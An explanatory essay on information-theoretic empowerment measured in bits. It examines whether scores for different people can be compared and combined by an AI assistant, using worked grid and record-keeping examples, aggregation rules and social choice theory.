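# Comparing empowerment in bits across people

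## What empowerment in bits measures and why it looks comparable

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory, the mathematical study of communication. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a drive that might suit any animal or robot in any surroundings. Researchers have since suggested that an AI system should raise the empowerment of the people it works with, reasoning that people with more influence over their surroundings are better placed to get whatever they want.

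An assistant with one user needs to know only whether an act would raise or lower that user's empowerment score. With two users, some acts will raise one score and lower the other, so the assistant has to weigh one person's gain in bits against the other's loss. This looks easy because both scores are in the same unit, but whether it is depends on what goes into them.

### Bits, mutual information and channel capacity

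A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding which of eight equally likely possibilities is true takes three such questions, so it gives 3 bits. In general, finding which of N equally likely possibilities is true gives log₂ N bits, even when N is not a power of two. For example, 25 possibilities give 4.64 bits.

If some possibilities are more likely than others, the average information is lower. This average is called entropy, and its formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the variable X takes the value x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to predict.

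Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. Salge, Glackin and Polani's 2013 survey, *Empowerment*, defines it as I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains once you know X. Suppose someone sets a lamp's switch by tossing a fair coin. If the lamp always follows the switch, the mutual information between them is 1 bit. If the wire is cut, it is zero. If the lamp does the opposite of what the switch is set to one time in ten, seeing the switch still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

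These figures depend on the coin. A person who sets a perfect switch to "on" nine times in ten produces only 0.47 bits of mutual information, and a person who never touches it produces none, though the wiring is the same. Channel capacity doesn't depend on the person's habits. A channel is a table giving the probability of each output for each input, and its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any way of choosing inputs can achieve. The perfect lamp has a capacity of 1 bit whoever owns it, and the unreliable one has 0.53 bits.

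### From channels to agents

In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent's body and surroundings together as a channel. The input is a sequence of n actions, and the output is the reading of the agent's sensors after the last of them. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

empowerment = max I(actions; later outcome),

where the maximum runs over every probability distribution on action sequences. The number n is the horizon, the count of time steps over which the agent's influence can work itself out.

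The maximum makes empowerment a measure of what an agent could do. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, illustrate the difference with an example from Polani, who is one of the paper's co-authors. A footballer with the ball has great potential influence over where it goes next. In front of an open goal the player will only ever shoot, so the influence that shows up in actual behaviour is much smaller. Empowerment counts the potential kind. (Some later work drops the maximisation and uses the mutual information under one given way of choosing actions, under the name of effective empowerment.)

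The 2005 definition also leaves out any influence that the agent cannot perceive. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will but never perceives any result, that ability adds nothing to the patient's score, even if a neurosurgeon can observe the firing. Work on assisting people usually relaxes this requirement by replacing sensor readings with future states of the world.

In the original 2005 definition, the agent picks its whole sequence of actions in advance, carries it out without observing the world along the way, and the outcome is the end point. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) instead lets the person watch the world and react, and treats the entire path of states as the outcome. Its formula uses directed information, a form of mutual information suited to channels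 with feedback. Under this formula, a person's empowerment is at most the number of steps multiplied by log₂ of the number of actions available at each step.

Empowerment is much simpler to calculate in a deterministic world, where each action sequence leads to exactly one outcome. The mutual information is H(outcome) − H(outcome|actions), and the second term is zero because anyone who knows the actions knows the outcome. That leaves H(outcome), which is highest when every reachable outcome is equally likely. The agent can achieve this by picking one action sequence for each outcome and choosing among those sequences uniformly at random. So if the agent can reach K distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ K, and computing it only requires counting those outcomes. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) gives the same rule and adds that a noisy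 channel requires an iterative method such as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves a guess at the best input distribution until the capacity converges.

Under the counting rule, duplicate actions add no empowerment. Buttons that do exactly the same thing count as one, however many there are.

### Ana and Ben

Ana, the first of two imaginary people who illustrate the rule, stands on a large open floor of squares. At each step she moves to one of the four neighbouring squares or stays put, and the outcome is the square she occupies at the end. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv gave the agent the same five actions in their first empowerment experiments, set in a grid maze.

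After n steps Ana can be on any square within n moves of her starting point, because she can use up spare steps by standing still. There is one square at distance zero and 4k squares at each distance k from 1 to n, so the total is 1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n), or 2n² + 2n + 1. That gives her 5 squares after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three. At three steps her empowerment is log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. She can choose from 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sequences of actions, but they lead to only 25 different squares, and her empowerment depends only on the number of squares.

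Walls would lower Ana's empowerment. Salge and colleagues reproduce a map of five-step empowerment in a maze of ten squares by ten, where the values run from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. This means the agent can reach 11 squares from the most cramped square and 46 from the best-placed one. On her open floor, Ana could reach 61 squares in five steps, which is 5.93 bits.

Ben stays in place and keeps a record. At each step he adds a 0 or a 1 to the end of it, and nothing is ever erased. The outcome is the whole record after the last step. Each sequence of actions leaves a different record, so n steps give 2ⁿ possible records, or n bits. After three steps, Ben has eight possible records and 3 bits of empowerment. The survey describes this type of agent, which can sense every action it has ever taken, and notes that its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of possible action sequences.

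Both scores follow the 2005 definition and count end points. If we counted whole paths instead, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, Ana would score 6.97 bits for her 125 routes and Ben would still score 3 bits.

### Why the numbers invite comparison

At three steps, Ana has 4.64 bits and Ben has 3. These look like amounts of the same thing, because an extra bit means twice as many distinguishable outcomes for either of them. The gap of 1.64 bits means Ana can bring about a little over three times as many distinguishable outcomes as Ben can.

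Utility, the quantity economists use to represent preferences, has no unit or zero of its own. An economist can multiply all of Ana's utilities by ten, or add a hundred to each, and still predict the same choices. Comparing her numbers with Ben's therefore requires a further assumption about how the two scales line up. Empowerment seems to need no such assumption, because the base of the logarithm sets the unit and zero means the same for everyone, that nothing the agent does affects the outcome. Salge and colleagues even call vanishing empowerment equivalent, in terms of the measure, to the agent's death.

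Some researchers already use the numbers as an absolute scale. Wilson and colleagues put a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random, and a cue at the base that reveals which is where. The agent has three actions: go left, go right or visit the cue. At the start, left and right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one action, leaving two distinct actions and log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Once the agent enters an arm, it can never leave, so every action has the same result and it has 0 bits. If it visits the cue first, all three actions lead to different predictable observations and it has log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. They label these conditions intermediate, low and high agency, and draw lessons for AI governance from the labels, such as that an agent at zero bits responds only to external constraints. However, all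 three scores belong to one agent in one small maze with one list of actions, and applying the labels to an agent in another environment is a further step.

The formula also has no variable for what Ana or Ben wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress this when they contrast empowerment with measures of how well people can attain goals. It is a large attraction for anyone who hopes to compare people, because they don't have to find out what Ana and Ben want, decide whose wants are worthier, or worry that one of them has expensive tastes.

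Empowerment is defined without goals, but there is some evidence that its results are not arbitrary. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) simulated a cart with a pole hinged on top and a controller that could push the cart left or right with a fixed force. They computed empowerment over ten pushes, using the pole's angle, sorted into 101 bins, as the outcome. The controller always chose the push that led to the state with higher empowerment. It kept the pole balanced upright, a classic exercise in control engineering, though nobody had given it that task. An upright pole can still fall either way or stay up, whereas a pole that has tipped too far will fall whatever the controller does. *Keep Your Options Open* acknowledges that counterexamples are easy to construct (somebody might want the pole to drop to the right), but points out that it is easy to get from upright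 to fallen and hard to get from fallen to upright.

The last attraction is that mutual information depends only on probabilities, so any one-to-one relabelling of outcomes leaves it unchanged. Ana has 25 squares whether their coordinates are in metres or feet, and Ben's score is the same whether he writes in ink or in pebbles. A person who could reach exactly eight squares on some other floor would also have Ben's score, because each square can be paired with one of his eight records. The formula can therefore be applied to bodies and surroundings that have nothing physical in common.

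### What "universal" meant

Klyubin and colleagues, who founded the field, called empowerment a "universal agent-centric measure of control" in the subtitle of their 2005 paper. They begin with three things that might guide behaviour: the concentration of sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social standing in its group and the money in a person's bank account. Each is specific to one kind of agent, but having more of it gives that agent more options. The bacterium lives longer and can swim to more places, the chimpanzee has a wider choice of mates, and the person can buy more. They proposed empowerment as the common quantity behind all three. They argue that it suits any combination of sensors and limbs and that nobody has to assign a meaning to the states from outside, which they believe is its greatest strength.

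In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues called empowerment universal because its definition is the same in every scenario. Once somebody has fixed the system, the agent, its sensors and actuators, their resolution and the time horizon, the value is calculated in the same way. But those choices may be quite different for two people, or for a chimpanzee and a banker, so the shared definition doesn't imply that their bits measure the same amount of anything.

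Salge and colleagues go further, writing that one can still compute a "comparable empowerment value" for an agent whose body has completely changed. They add that one can in principle compare the average empowerment of different organisms. Their example is a digital organism that a researcher examines today and again after several generations of simulated evolution, to see whether a new sensor or limb has made it more empowered. They expect small changes to an organism's sensors and limbs to leave its values comparable. These comparisons follow a single line of descent, and the survey gives no argument for extending them to creatures with unrelated bodies and surroundings.

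The experiments also compare similar cases. In one, the 2005 paper used simulated evolution to design a sensor for an agent on a grid with a signal source at its centre. The sensor had at most 20 detection points and reported which of them received the strongest signal, so it could convey at most log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. For an agent starting ten squares east of the source, evolution found a sensor that reached this limit. For one starting 20 squares east and 20 squares along the other axis, where a few steps hardly change the direction of the signal, the best sensor gave 2.81 bits. These figures can reasonably be compared because the agent makes the same moves over the same four steps in the same world, and only its starting place and sensor differ, whereas nearly everything differs between Ana and Ben.

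### From robots to people

For roughly its first decade, empowerment was mainly a quantity that an agent computed about itself. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied it to human beings. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, but a robot that doesn't understand the word "harm" cannot follow a rule against causing it. Salge and Polani proposed to express part of the laws' purpose numerically. Among other things, the robot would protect its human partner by maintaining that person's empowerment. They offered this as a heuristic to accompany the robot's main job and did not claim it was a complete account of ethical behaviour.

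Researchers working on AI assistance took up empowerment because it promised a way to help users without having to work out what they want, which is difficult. *AvE* (2020) added a measure of human empowerment to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and describes itself as the first work to use the concept successfully to assist real people. Its assistants helped users reach goals the assistants had no information about, though they could not outperform an assistant that knew the goal from the start. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) also takes this approach. Its method assumes a single human, and the paper warns that practitioners must be careful about whose empowerment they maximise, given historical inequities in the distribution of power.

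When agents share an environment, one agent's empowerment can depend on what the others do, and Salge and colleagues report cases in which one agent can gain empowerment only by reducing another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant devoted to one user can reduce a bystander's empowerment. The research offers little guidance on how to weigh one person's empowerment against another's. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, note that the empowerment literature does not account for aggregation across several humans. To do this, they propose a different measure, also in bits, which counts the goals a person could attain.

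Sometimes a comparison between two people needs no theory. The 2025 paper on bystanders describes two agents locked in separate rooms, only one of whom has a key, and says that the one with the key has more empowerment. If the rooms are alike, the agent with the key can do everything the other can and can also leave, so any sensible measure of power would rank that agent higher.

Neither Ana nor Ben has all the other's options plus some more, because nothing Ana does leaves a lasting record and Ben never goes anywhere. They are ranked only by the count of 25 outcomes against eight, which depends on somebody's decision to count each square on the floor and each line of symbols as one outcome. An assistant that took the bits at face value would treat Ana as better off by 1.64 bits, but it is unclear whether she has more power than Ben.

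## Choosing how to combine people's scores

An assistant that takes Ana's 4.64 bits and Ben's 3 bits at face value still needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines everyone's scores into one number for the assistant to raise. The simplest rule adds the scores, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* did with one user and one bystander. Other rules multiply the scores, use only the lowest one, or give extra weight to people who have few bits. The choice of rule is partly ethical, and it also determines which errors in the scores can change what the assistant does.

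### Scale factors and offsets

Imagine an agreed standard for measuring influence, and let E be the score a person would get under it. The score that the assistant's model records may be different. A simple way to write the difference is

recorded score = a·E + b,

where a is the person's scale factor and b is their offset. This is a simplification. A real model can distort scores in ways that no straight line describes, and it may turn out that no such standard exists. But it is enough to show how the rules differ.

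Suppose the standard counts only the symbols in Ben's record, while the assistant's model also counts which of eight inks he uses. He can use any ink for any record, so the model counts eight times as many outcomes. This adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits to his score however many records he can make, so his offset is 3. Now suppose the model ignores ink but covers two separate rounds of record-keeping, while the standard covers only one. This squares the number of outcomes and doubles his score, so his scale factor is 2. If Ben's score under the standard is 3 bits, the model gives him 6 bits in either case.

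### One choice under four rules

The assistant has time for one of two favours. It can open a door for Ana, which would double the number of squares she can reach from 25 to 50 and raise her score from 4.64 bits to 5.64. Or it can change Ben's task so that he could stop after one or two symbols. He would then have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible records instead of 8, and his score would rise from 3 bits to 3.81.

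Three of the rules are the sum of the scores, their product and their minimum. The fourth comes from Heitzig and Potham, who designed it for their own measure of attainable goals, though it works for any scores in bits:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI).

Here I is a person's recorded score and Σ adds up the terms for everyone. ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the rule favours people with few bits. If ξ is 1 and the world is deterministic, 2^(−I) is one divided by the number of outcomes the person can bring about. Helping Ana then gives a total of 1/50 + 1/8 = 0.145, and helping Ben gives 1/25 + 1/14 = 0.111. A smaller total means a larger P, so the assistant helps Ben.

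The table shows each rule's value if the assistant helps Ana and if it helps Ben, and which person the assistant would choose under that rule.

| Rule | Both scores accurate | Ben's offset is 3 | Ben's scale factor is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8.64 or 8.45: Ana | 11.64 or 11.45: Ana | 11.64 or 12.26: Ben |
| Product | 16.9 or 17.7: Ben | 33.9 or 31.6: Ana | 33.9 or 35.4: Ben |
| Minimum | 3 or 3.81: Ben | 5.64 or 4.64: Ana | 5.64 or 4.64: Ana |
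| P, with ξ = 1 | 2.79 or 3.17: Ben | 4.81 or 4.35: Ana | 4.81 or 4.47: Ana |

The offset doesn't change which favour gives the higher sum, because Ben has his three extra bits whichever favour the assistant does. The scale factor does change it, because it raises Ben's recorded gain from 0.81 bits to 1.61, which is more than Ana's gain of 1. In a sum, a scale factor is a weight on that person's gains and losses.

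With a product, by contrast, doubling Ben's score doesn't change the order of the two favours, because it doubles the product for both. Adding a 3-bit offset to his score does change the order, because a product depends on the percentage by which each score rises. Ben's gain is 27% of 3 bits but 13% of 6 bits, while Ana's is 22%. If anyone has 0 bits, the product is zero whatever the others have, so it can't rank two options that each leave someone at 0 bits.

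Either kind of error can affect the assistant's choice when it combines scores by taking the minimum. Each error lifts Ben's recorded score above Ana's, and improving his score further then doesn't raise the minimum. But neither kind of error would affect the choice if the same person had the lowest recorded score whatever the assistant did.

Under P, adding an offset b to a person's score E multiplies their term by 2^(−ξb), since 2^(−ξ(E+b)) = 2^(−ξb) × 2^(−ξE). With ξ = 1, adding three bits to Ben's score multiplies his term by 1/8 for every option, so all his gains and losses count for an eighth as much relative to Ana's. Multiplying his score by a scale factor a changes his term to 2^(−ξaE), as if he had his own value of ξ.

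### How much one more bit counts

Under a sum, one more bit raises the total by one, whoever gets it. Under P it depends on how many bits each person already has. Differentiating P with respect to one person's score gives the weight of a small gain in bits for that person:

weight per bit = ξ·2^(−ξI) ÷ (the sum of 2^(−ξI) over everyone).

With accurate scores and ξ = 1, Ana's term is 1/25 and Ben's is 1/8. The weights are 0.24 for Ana and 0.76 for Ben, so a small gain for Ben counts about three times as much as the same gain for Ana.

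Adding the three spurious bits for ink lowers Ben's weight from 0.76 to 0.28. His weight relative to Ana's falls exactly eightfold, but his weight itself falls by less because his term made up most of the denominator, which shrinks too. In a larger group, the denominator hardly changes. If Ben is one of a hundred people with 3 bits each, the spurious bits cut his weight from 0.01 to 0.00126, or about eightfold.

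The size of this effect depends on ξ. As ξ approaches zero, P ranks options as a sum does and offsets stop mattering, while increasing ξ brings P closer to the minimum. Three spurious bits multiply a person's term by 0.81 if ξ is 0.1 and by 1/64 if ξ is 2.

### The two parts of implicit weight

A person presumably cares less about bits than about whether the assistant will act when it could make a real difference to them. A person's implicit weight is how much a given real improvement for them raises the assistant's objective, relative to an improvement for someone else. It has two parts, which multiply together:

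- the bits the person gains per real improvement
- the amount the objective gains per bit.

Under a sum, the second part is 1 for everybody, so any difference in implicit weight comes from the first. Under P, both parts vary, and they can move in opposite directions. Ben's scale factor of 2 doubles the bits he gains from any improvement, but it also raises his recorded score from 3 bits to 6, which makes each bit he gains count for about an eighth as much in a large group. His implicit weight therefore falls to about a quarter of what it was, whereas under a sum it would double. So somebody who makes the model of Ben more detailed, perhaps to do him justice, may help him under a sum but harm him under P.

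In a large group, a larger scale factor raises a person's implicit weight under P only while their recorded score is below 1/(ξ ln 2), which is 1.44 bits when ξ is 1. In any reasonably rich model, most people would score well above that. An offset is simpler because it changes only the second part.

The logarithm in the score affects the first part as well. One more option is worth 0.17 bits to Ben, who has eight, and 0.057 bits to Ana, who has 25, so a sum of bits gives Ben's extra option three times the weight of Ana's. (Adding people's bits is the same as multiplying their numbers of options and taking the logarithm.) Under P with ξ = 1, Ben's extra option counts nine times as much as Ana's. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives a similar example for people with many options. If the AI takes one option from such a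 person, it must make up for it by giving at least two options to someone with the same number, or at least five to someone with twice as many.

### What social choice theory says about errors

Economists and philosophers have long faced the same problem with welfare. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences or levels of welfare into a collective ranking. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) recounts how Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no rule can turn people's separate rankings into a collective one while meeting four seemingly reasonable conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed giving the rule numerical scores and stating explicitly how much of the information in them is real. An invariance condition does this by specifying which changes to the scores carry no information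 and requiring the rule to rank the options the same way before and after any such change.

Unit comparability means that we can compare the sizes of people's gains and losses but not their levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines this as the condition that replacing each person's welfare W with aW + b changes nothing, where a is the same for everyone but b can differ from person to person. We can then say that Ana gains twice as much as Ben loses, but not that she has more than he does. Level comparability means that we can compare people's levels but not the sizes of their gains and losses. We can stretch or squeeze the scale in any way that keeps the order, as long as we do the same for everyone. We can then say that Ana has more than Ben, but not that she gains twice as much as he loses.

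Each condition leaves few rules standing. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, combined unit comparability with three other requirements:

- The ranking of two options depends only on the scores in those two options.
- An option ranks higher if someone gains and nobody loses.
- It makes no difference which person has which score.

They proved that only the sum satisfies all of this. When they replaced unit comparability with level comparability and added two mild conditions, they got leximin, which is the minimum with ties broken by the next-lowest score. A later survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002), includes the result that if scores are positive and each person can have their own scale factor but no offset, the product is the only continuous rule that treats people's scores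 alike and rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses.

Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility still holds if a rule must be unaffected by both individual offsets and individual scale factors. In d'Aspremont and Gevers' setting, the only rules that meet this requirement are dictatorships, in which one person's score decides everything. So a designer who wants an AI to take several people into account has to choose some way of comparing their scores.

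P relies on more assumptions about the scores than the sum does. Its ranking stays the same if everyone's score shifts by the same amount, but can change if the shifts differ between people. P also assumes that the size of a bit is fixed, since doubling everyone's scores has the same effect as doubling ξ. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe this as a case where people share a natural unit but their common zero is arbitrary. Bits look like a natural unit, but if a designer doubles every score by modelling people over a longer period, the rule becomes more averse to inequality, even though nobody chose that.

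One reason to want a fixed unit is that it allows a rule to become more averse to inequality as the inequality grows. Roberts shows that a rule can't do this if both the common zero and the common unit are arbitrary. If such a rule ranks scores of 8 and 14 as equal to 10 and 10, it must also rank 9 and 12, and 6 and 18, as equal to them. P can become more averse as inequality grows. If two people start at 10 bits each and ξ = 1, it takes a gain of about 0.77 bits for one to make up for a loss of half a bit for the other, and no gain can make up for a loss of one bit.

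The two kinds of comparability may be less distinct than this suggests. *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* argues that, under very general conditions, anyone who can compare people's levels in general can also compare the sizes of their gains.

### The axioms behind Heitzig and Potham's rule

Heitzig and Potham derive P from axioms, conditions they think a rule should meet. One axiom, anonymity, requires P to depend only on which scores occur and how often, so P stays the same if Ana and Ben swap scores. P must also be continuous and rise when anyone's score rises. If one person's score is the same in two situations, its value must not affect which situation ranks higher. These conditions imply that the rule puts every score through the same function f, adds up the results and applies some increasing function to the total.

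The next axiom narrows down f. In their measure, delaying everybody's goals alike takes the same number of bits from each person, and they require that such a delay never change the ranking. That is invariance to a common offset. Only three shapes of f satisfy it:

- A straight line, which gives the sum.
- An exponential that grows faster and faster, which favours those who already have most.
- An exponential that levels off, −2^(−ξI), which gives P.

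Inequality aversion selects the third option. The axiom, called the Pigou–Dalton principle in welfare economics, requires P to rise when bits move from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. A sum fails this test because the transfer leaves it unchanged. Heitzig and Potham also give an alternative axiom that leads to the same choice. It requires some losses to be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. Another axiom requires that adding a person with unlimited power leave P unchanged, whereas in a sum that person would outweigh everyone else. The outer logarithm comes from requiring that P for a single person add up across independent parts of that person's life.

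Their Corollary 4.1 indicates how strong the resulting protection is. Suppose several people have 1 bit each, and an act would take one of them down to 0. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k of the others can outweigh this loss. With ξ = 1, this holds only for gains to one other person. The 2025 paper sets ξ = 1 for this reason, to protect a person's last binary choice. But if two others each go from 1 bit to more than 2 bits, P rises despite the loss. To protect the last bit against gains to a thousand others, ξ has to be about 10.

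The authors acknowledge that this level of inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights. But the rule protects more than a person's last bit. Adding the same number of bits to everyone's score doesn't change P's rankings, so the same arithmetic applies at every level. If two people have 21 bits each, or about two million options, and one of them falls to 20 bits, or about one million, then with ξ = 1 no gain to the other can make up for the loss. Few people would defend keeping that 21st bit as a minimal right, so the argument from rights supports only part of what the rule does.

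### Why anonymity doesn't guarantee equal treatment

Anonymity seems to treat Ana and Ben equally. D'Aspremont and Gevers justify it by arguing that the list of levels matters, not the names attached to them. Their argument works only if the same score means the same thing for everyone.

Suppose that by the agreed standard Ana has 3 bits and Ben has 1, and that Ben's model adds its usual three bits for ink. The recorded scores are 3 and 4. If the two people traded places, so that Ana had 1 bit and Ben had 3, the recorded scores would be 1 and 6. P with ξ = 1 is 2.42 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. A rule that treated the two people alike would rank the cases equally, but this one ranks the case where Ana has more bits well above the other. It still satisfies the anonymity axiom, because the axiom is about exchanging recorded scores, and trading places changes the scores themselves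 instead of exchanging them.

A sum would rank these two cases equally, with 7 recorded bits in each. But if Ben has a scale factor of 2 instead of an offset, the sum is 5 when Ana has more and 7 when Ben has more. Without anonymity, unit comparability would allow sums that give each person a different weight. Anonymity requires equal weights in the formula, but unequal scale factors in the scores have the same effect as unequal weights.

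The offset also undermines Corollary 4.1. Suppose Ben has one real choice left, worth 1 bit, but his model records it as 4 bits. If the assistant takes that choice away, his recorded score falls from 4 to 3 and his term in the total rises by 1/16. Raising Ana's options from two to three lowers her term by 1/6. So the assistant would take Ben's last choice to give Ana a third option, even with the value of ξ meant to prevent this. The axiom about delays doesn't help, because it deals with an offset that everyone shares, and only Ben has this one.

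### The case for a sum and the case for inequality aversion

The main argument against adding up people's scores is that it lets an AI concentrate power. Taking Ben's last bit to raise Ana from 20 bits to 21.1 would increase the sum, even though Ana would go from about a million options to a little over two million and Ben would be left with no choice at all. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that this indifference to distribution comes with the invariance condition. If levels carry no information, a rule can't depend on who is worse off.

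Suppose the assistant has ten units of a resource to hand out, and each unit is worth one bit to whoever receives it. The sum is 10 whether Ana and Ben get five each or Ana gets everything. P with ξ = 1 is 4 if they get five each and about 0 if Ana gets everything. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a fixed number of bits per unit is plausible for money, if people use it to pay others to make independent choices in their favour.

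The sum needs less information, though. It requires only that a bit gained mean the same for everyone. The logarithm already makes it favour people with few options. The sum also lets an assistant judge a decision about Ben's home without knowing about his work, as long as the two are independent. Under P, his bits at work reduce the weight of his bits at home. That is reasonable if he is powerful at work, but an error anywhere in the assistant's model of him then affects every decision about him. Heitzig and Potham note that their rule can't add up across independent parts of life when there is more than one person.

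Raising ξ increases both the protection and the sensitivity to offsets. At ξ = 10, the value needed to protect one person's last bit against gains to a thousand others, three spurious bits reduce a person's weight about a billionfold, and a tenth of a bit halves it. A different inequality-averse formula wouldn't solve this, because by the 1977 theorem the sum is the only rule of its kind that is immune to individual offsets. Strong inequality aversion therefore looks like a poor choice unless designers can keep offsets very small. A sum looks safer where they can't, provided they can keep people's scale factors close together.

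If they can't do that either, they might use Sen's idea of partial comparability, which Roberts describes. Sen's example is the Emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined loss of all the other Romans, even if nobody can put exact numbers on either. They would consider every plausible set of scale factors and rank one option above another only if it comes out ahead under all of them. Suppose Ben's true weight relative to Ana's could be anything from half to double what the model implies. The assistant could then approve a change that gives Ana 1 bit more and Ben 0.4 bits less, since even double his loss is only 0.8. But it couldn't choose between opening Ana's door and letting Ben finish early, because Ben's gain of 0.81 bits could be worth anything from 0.4 to 1.6 of hers. Roberts also mentions averaging over the possible sets of scale factors,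 which always gives an answer but involves some guesswork about how likely each one is.

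## Choosing actions, time steps and the horizon

The offset and scale factor in Ben's score came from invented errors, but ordinary modelling choices have the same effects. To compute an empowerment score, someone has to list the actions a person can take and decide how long a step lasts and how many steps to look ahead. None of these has an obviously correct answer, and a choice that suits Ana may distort Ben's score.

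### The ceiling on a person's bits

Mutual information is symmetric, so empowerment also equals the entropy of the actions minus whatever uncertainty about them remains once we know the outcome. It therefore can't exceed the entropy of the actions. If the action set A contains |A| actions, there are |A|ⁿ sequences of n steps, and their entropy is at most

log₂ |A|ⁿ = n·log₂ |A| bits.

Ben has two actions, so his ceiling is 1 bit per step, and he reaches it because every sequence leaves its own record. Ana has five, so her ceiling is 2.32 bits per step, or 6.97 bits over three steps. She gets only 4.64 because many of her routes end on the same square. (If actions vary continuously, like a push of any strength, there is no list to count, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) limits the total strength of the actions instead.)

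### When a longer list of actions adds bits

If a modeller splits Ben's action "write a 1" into writing it with his left hand and writing it with his right, his ceiling over three steps rises from 3 bits to 4.75. But the record looks the same whichever hand he used, so the new action is a duplicate and his score stays at 3 bits. (Duplicates can matter under effective empowerment, which has no maximisation to correct for them.) If the modeller instead splits the action into writing a tall 1 and a short 1, and the record shows the difference, Ben can leave 27 different records and scores the full 4.75 bits.

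In a noisy world, a new action doesn't increase empowerment if the person could get the same outcome probabilities by choosing at random among the actions they already had. A third lamp button that turns the lamp on half the time gives the same probabilities as tossing a coin to choose between "on" and "off", so the capacity stays at 1 bit.

Doing nothing can count as an action, as it does in Ana's model. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes a similar grid with only the four moves, which gives 2 bits after one step instead of 2.32. If Ana had to move at every step, she could reach 16 squares in three steps and would have 4 bits.

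Ben, by contrast, has had to write at every step. If he could pause, leaving no mark for that step, he could produce any record of up to three symbols, including an empty one. That makes 15 records, or 3.91 bits. Ana's lead of 1.64 bits would shrink to 0.74 if both could pause, and to 1 if neither could. Over a long horizon, being able to pause adds almost exactly one bit to either person's empowerment, so a modeller who lets only one of them pause adds an offset to that person's score.

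Other additions raise Ana's score by a roughly fixed number of bits but multiply Ben's by a roughly constant factor. If Ana could also move diagonally, she could reach (2n + 1)² squares in n steps. That is 49 squares after three steps, a gain of 0.97 bits, and the gain stays below 1 bit however many steps she takes. If Ben got a third symbol, his score would rise from n bits to 1.585n, a gain of 1.75 bits over three steps and 11.7 over twenty.

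### How long a step lasts

Suppose Ana starts keeping records too. Ben writes a binary symbol every second, while she takes a minute to write one. Over one minute he can leave 2⁶⁰ different records and she can leave two, so he has 60 bits of empowerment and she has 1.

A model with one-second steps gets this right only if it lets Ana finish a symbol once every sixty steps. If it lets everyone write one symbol per step, it gives her 60 bits too, although she has only 1. With one-minute steps and one symbol per step, both people get 1 bit, so the comparison doesn't show that Ben is faster.

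A one-minute step can still be accurate if each of Ben's actions is a string of 60 symbols. His action set then has about a billion billion members, and its logarithm is 60 bits. The length of the step therefore doesn't distort the scores by itself. They depend on how many distinct things the model lets a person do in a given amount of clock time. In practice, a billion billion actions are too many to list, and a modeller who shortens everyone's list to a manageable size will reduce the fastest person's score the most.

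Short steps also let a person choose when to act. Suppose Ben can press a button once during a minute or leave it alone. With a one-minute step, he has two outcomes and 1 bit of empowerment. If the outcome includes the time of the press, one-second steps give him 61 outcomes and 5.93 bits, and steps of a tenth of a second give him 601 outcomes and 9.23 bits.

Neuroscientists met the same problem when measuring how much information nerve cells carry in their spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) gives the maximum as about log₂(e/rΔτ) bits per spike, where r is the average number of spikes per second, Δτ is the time resolution and e is 2.718. At five spikes per second, this comes to 5.8 bits if we time the spikes to a hundredth of a second and 9.1 bits if we time them to a thousandth. The relevant resolution is the one at which neurons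 can generate and detect spikes. For Ben, the equivalent would be the smallest timing difference he can produce on purpose. This standard is sensible, but it would give a pianist much shorter time steps than someone with a tremor.

### Three ways a score can grow with the horizon

After choosing the actions and the time step, the modeller must choose the horizon, or how far ahead to look. The table gives scores in bits at several horizons for Ana on her open floor, Ana in the corner of a closed room of ten by ten squares, and Ben.

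| Steps | Ana, open floor | Ana, closed room | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.64 | 3.32 | 3 |
| 6 | 6.41 | 4.81 | 6 |
| 7 | 6.82 | 5.17 | 7 |
| 20 | 9.72 | 6.64 | 20 |
| 60 | 12.84 | 6.64 | 60 |

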